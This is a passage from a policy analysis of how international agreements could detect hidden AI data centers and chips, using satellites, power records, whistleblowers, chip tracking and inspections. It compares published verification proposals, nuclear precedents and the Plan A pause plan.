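A site that satellites miss may still appear in electricity records, or an employee may report it. Wasil and colleagues compare combining detection methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The combination is less effective if the methods miss the same sites.

Suppose satellites find 60% of undeclared sites, power records 50% and human sources 40%. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss a site is

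0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

so at least one of them finds the site 88% of the time.

Now suppose that half of the undeclared sites are merely unreported, while the owners of the other half work hard to hide them. Hiding a site lowers all three of its detection rates.

| Kind of site | Satellites | Power records | Human sources | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported but not concealed | 90% | 80% | 70% | 99% |
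| Deliberately concealed | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 50% | 40% | 75% |

Each method still finds the same share of sites on average, but together the three find 75% instead of 88%. They find only 50% of the concealed sites, which matter most to an agreement. Anyone who tested the methods only on ordinary data centers would overestimate how well they find concealed ones, because they detect nearly all the ordinary sites.

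False alarms limit the benefit further. If each method wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, and these errors are independent, 14% of innocent sites get at least one flag, or about 190 of 1,325 data centers. Requiring two flags would reduce the false alarms to about 10, but would also reduce the share of concealed sites detected from 50% to 10%.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent. This assumption is reasonable when a site escapes notice by accident, since an ordinary-looking building may still have a large electricity bill. It is less safe when one well-funded owner is trying to evade both.

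Sometimes, however, hiding from one method makes a site more visible to another. A site that generates its own power disappears from the utility's records but has turbines, hot exhaust and a fuel supply. Two methods that fail in opposite circumstances are more useful together than two independent ones. Observers should therefore combine methods that are hard to evade with the same precaution, even if one of them is weak on its own.

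### What verification proposals rely on

Three of the main proposals for verifying AI agreements all combine outside observation with some kind of access. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

| Method | Wasil and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft or drones | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monitoring electricity use to find hidden sites | Yes | Yes | No |
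| Cyber or signals intelligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Financial records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register of chip locations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Five of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe need no permission from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The other two use the chips themselves, which would report their location or any forbidden use.

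The paper calls infrared images "particularly promising" for finding concealed sites because heat is hard to mask. This is too optimistic about satellites, whose thermal images miss most of a site's heat. The paper is more persuasive on whistleblowers. It describes an American program that pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In one 2016 case, three people received $83 million for reports that led to a $415 million settlement. Rewards may work less well in a country where reporting a secret project is dangerous, which is one reason the paper also proposes regular interviews with employees.

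Scher and Thiergart would locate computing mainly by tracking chips and their supply chain rather than "hoping to detect secret data centers". They argue that covert sites may be hard to find, developers can link many small sites, and few companies make the chips. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. Remote location checks would need more secure chips, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart warn that even sites with about 5,000 chips might matter if developers can link them. At 1.48 kW each, 5,000 H100s need 7.4 MW, which is below the supposed limit for satellite detection.

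Chip tracking works best for chips that nobody has sold yet. For existing chips it depends on sales records, which smuggling makes less reliable.

Baker and colleagues use satellite images and open sources mainly to help find suspect sites for inspectors to visit. They also suggest requesting records from companies that supply other specialized data center equipment. These records could reveal a site even if its chips were smuggled. Inspectors would also look for hidden rooms inside known data centers, where an extra cluster might not change the outside of the building.

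In all three proposals, inspectors have to confirm or rule out what outsiders can only suspect. This lowers the standard that outside evidence has to meet. A satellite image that suggests a 20% chance of a hidden cluster is too weak to support an accusation, but it may be enough to justify a visit if the agreement allows one at short notice.

### The nuclear comparison

Governments have tried to hide nuclear facilities for decades, with mixed results. Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow became public in 2002 and 2009, while still under construction. Iraq hid its enrichment program more successfully. Routine visits to declared sites missed the program's full extent, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency now uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan inspections.

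These cases suggest that outsiders can find large secret projects, especially during construction, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many sites remain hidden. Iraq's program showed that undeclared sites can exist even when inspections of declared sites find nothing wrong.

Hidden computing is in some ways harder to find than hidden uranium enrichment. Enriching uranium can leave particles that inspectors can collect and analyze, whereas chips leave no such residue. A secret data center is also harder to distinguish from ordinary ones, because there are hundreds of ordinary data centers above 10 MW and far fewer enrichment plants. A training run may take only a few months, and the developer can copy the finished model and move it in minutes.

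In other ways, a large AI cluster is harder to hide than a small centrifuge plant. It needs far more electricity, and it loses value quickly as newer chips appear, so its owner would have to keep acquiring hardware and risk discovery each time.

A hidden project is also more likely to be discovered the longer it lasts. Suppose observers have a 5% chance of discovering a hidden site each month. They would have a 71% chance of finding it over 21 months of construction and a three-month run, but only a 14% chance over the run alone. A government could avoid much of the construction time by placing chips in an existing building, and searches that focus on new construction would be least likely to detect this.

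### Plans for a pause in 2026

Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed recent plan for an agreement between the United States and China. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an unofficial account by a contributor, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centers that both sides can audit. The group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in huge data centers and many of the rest can be traced through sales records.

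The remaining 1.5% could still be significant. It is about 300,000 H100e of Koopmanschap and Barten's world total of 20.2 million, and 27,000 of the roughly 1.8 million estimated to be in China. At 40% utilization, 27,000 H100e would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 11 days, but would take about a year and a half to complete the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The group accepts this risk because a hidden project would have far less computing power than the rest of the world. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. On this reasoning, detection can be imperfect as long as it limits how much computing power stays hidden.

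The 98.5% figure looks too high for China. Smuggled chips make up about a third of the country's computing in Epoch AI's median estimate, and the sellers' records may lead to the wrong buyer. The United States would need China's cooperation, inspections or informants to find nearly all of the chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says its team members' intuitions about them differed.

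Another proposal, *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, argues that a joint slowdown is already technically possible and lacks only political will. Scher and Thiergart also think countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement soon, but they say most of the technical methods need years of development. Until then, inspectors would have to do much of the verification in person. If a government refused them entry, others would have to rely on satellites, informants and incomplete chip records.
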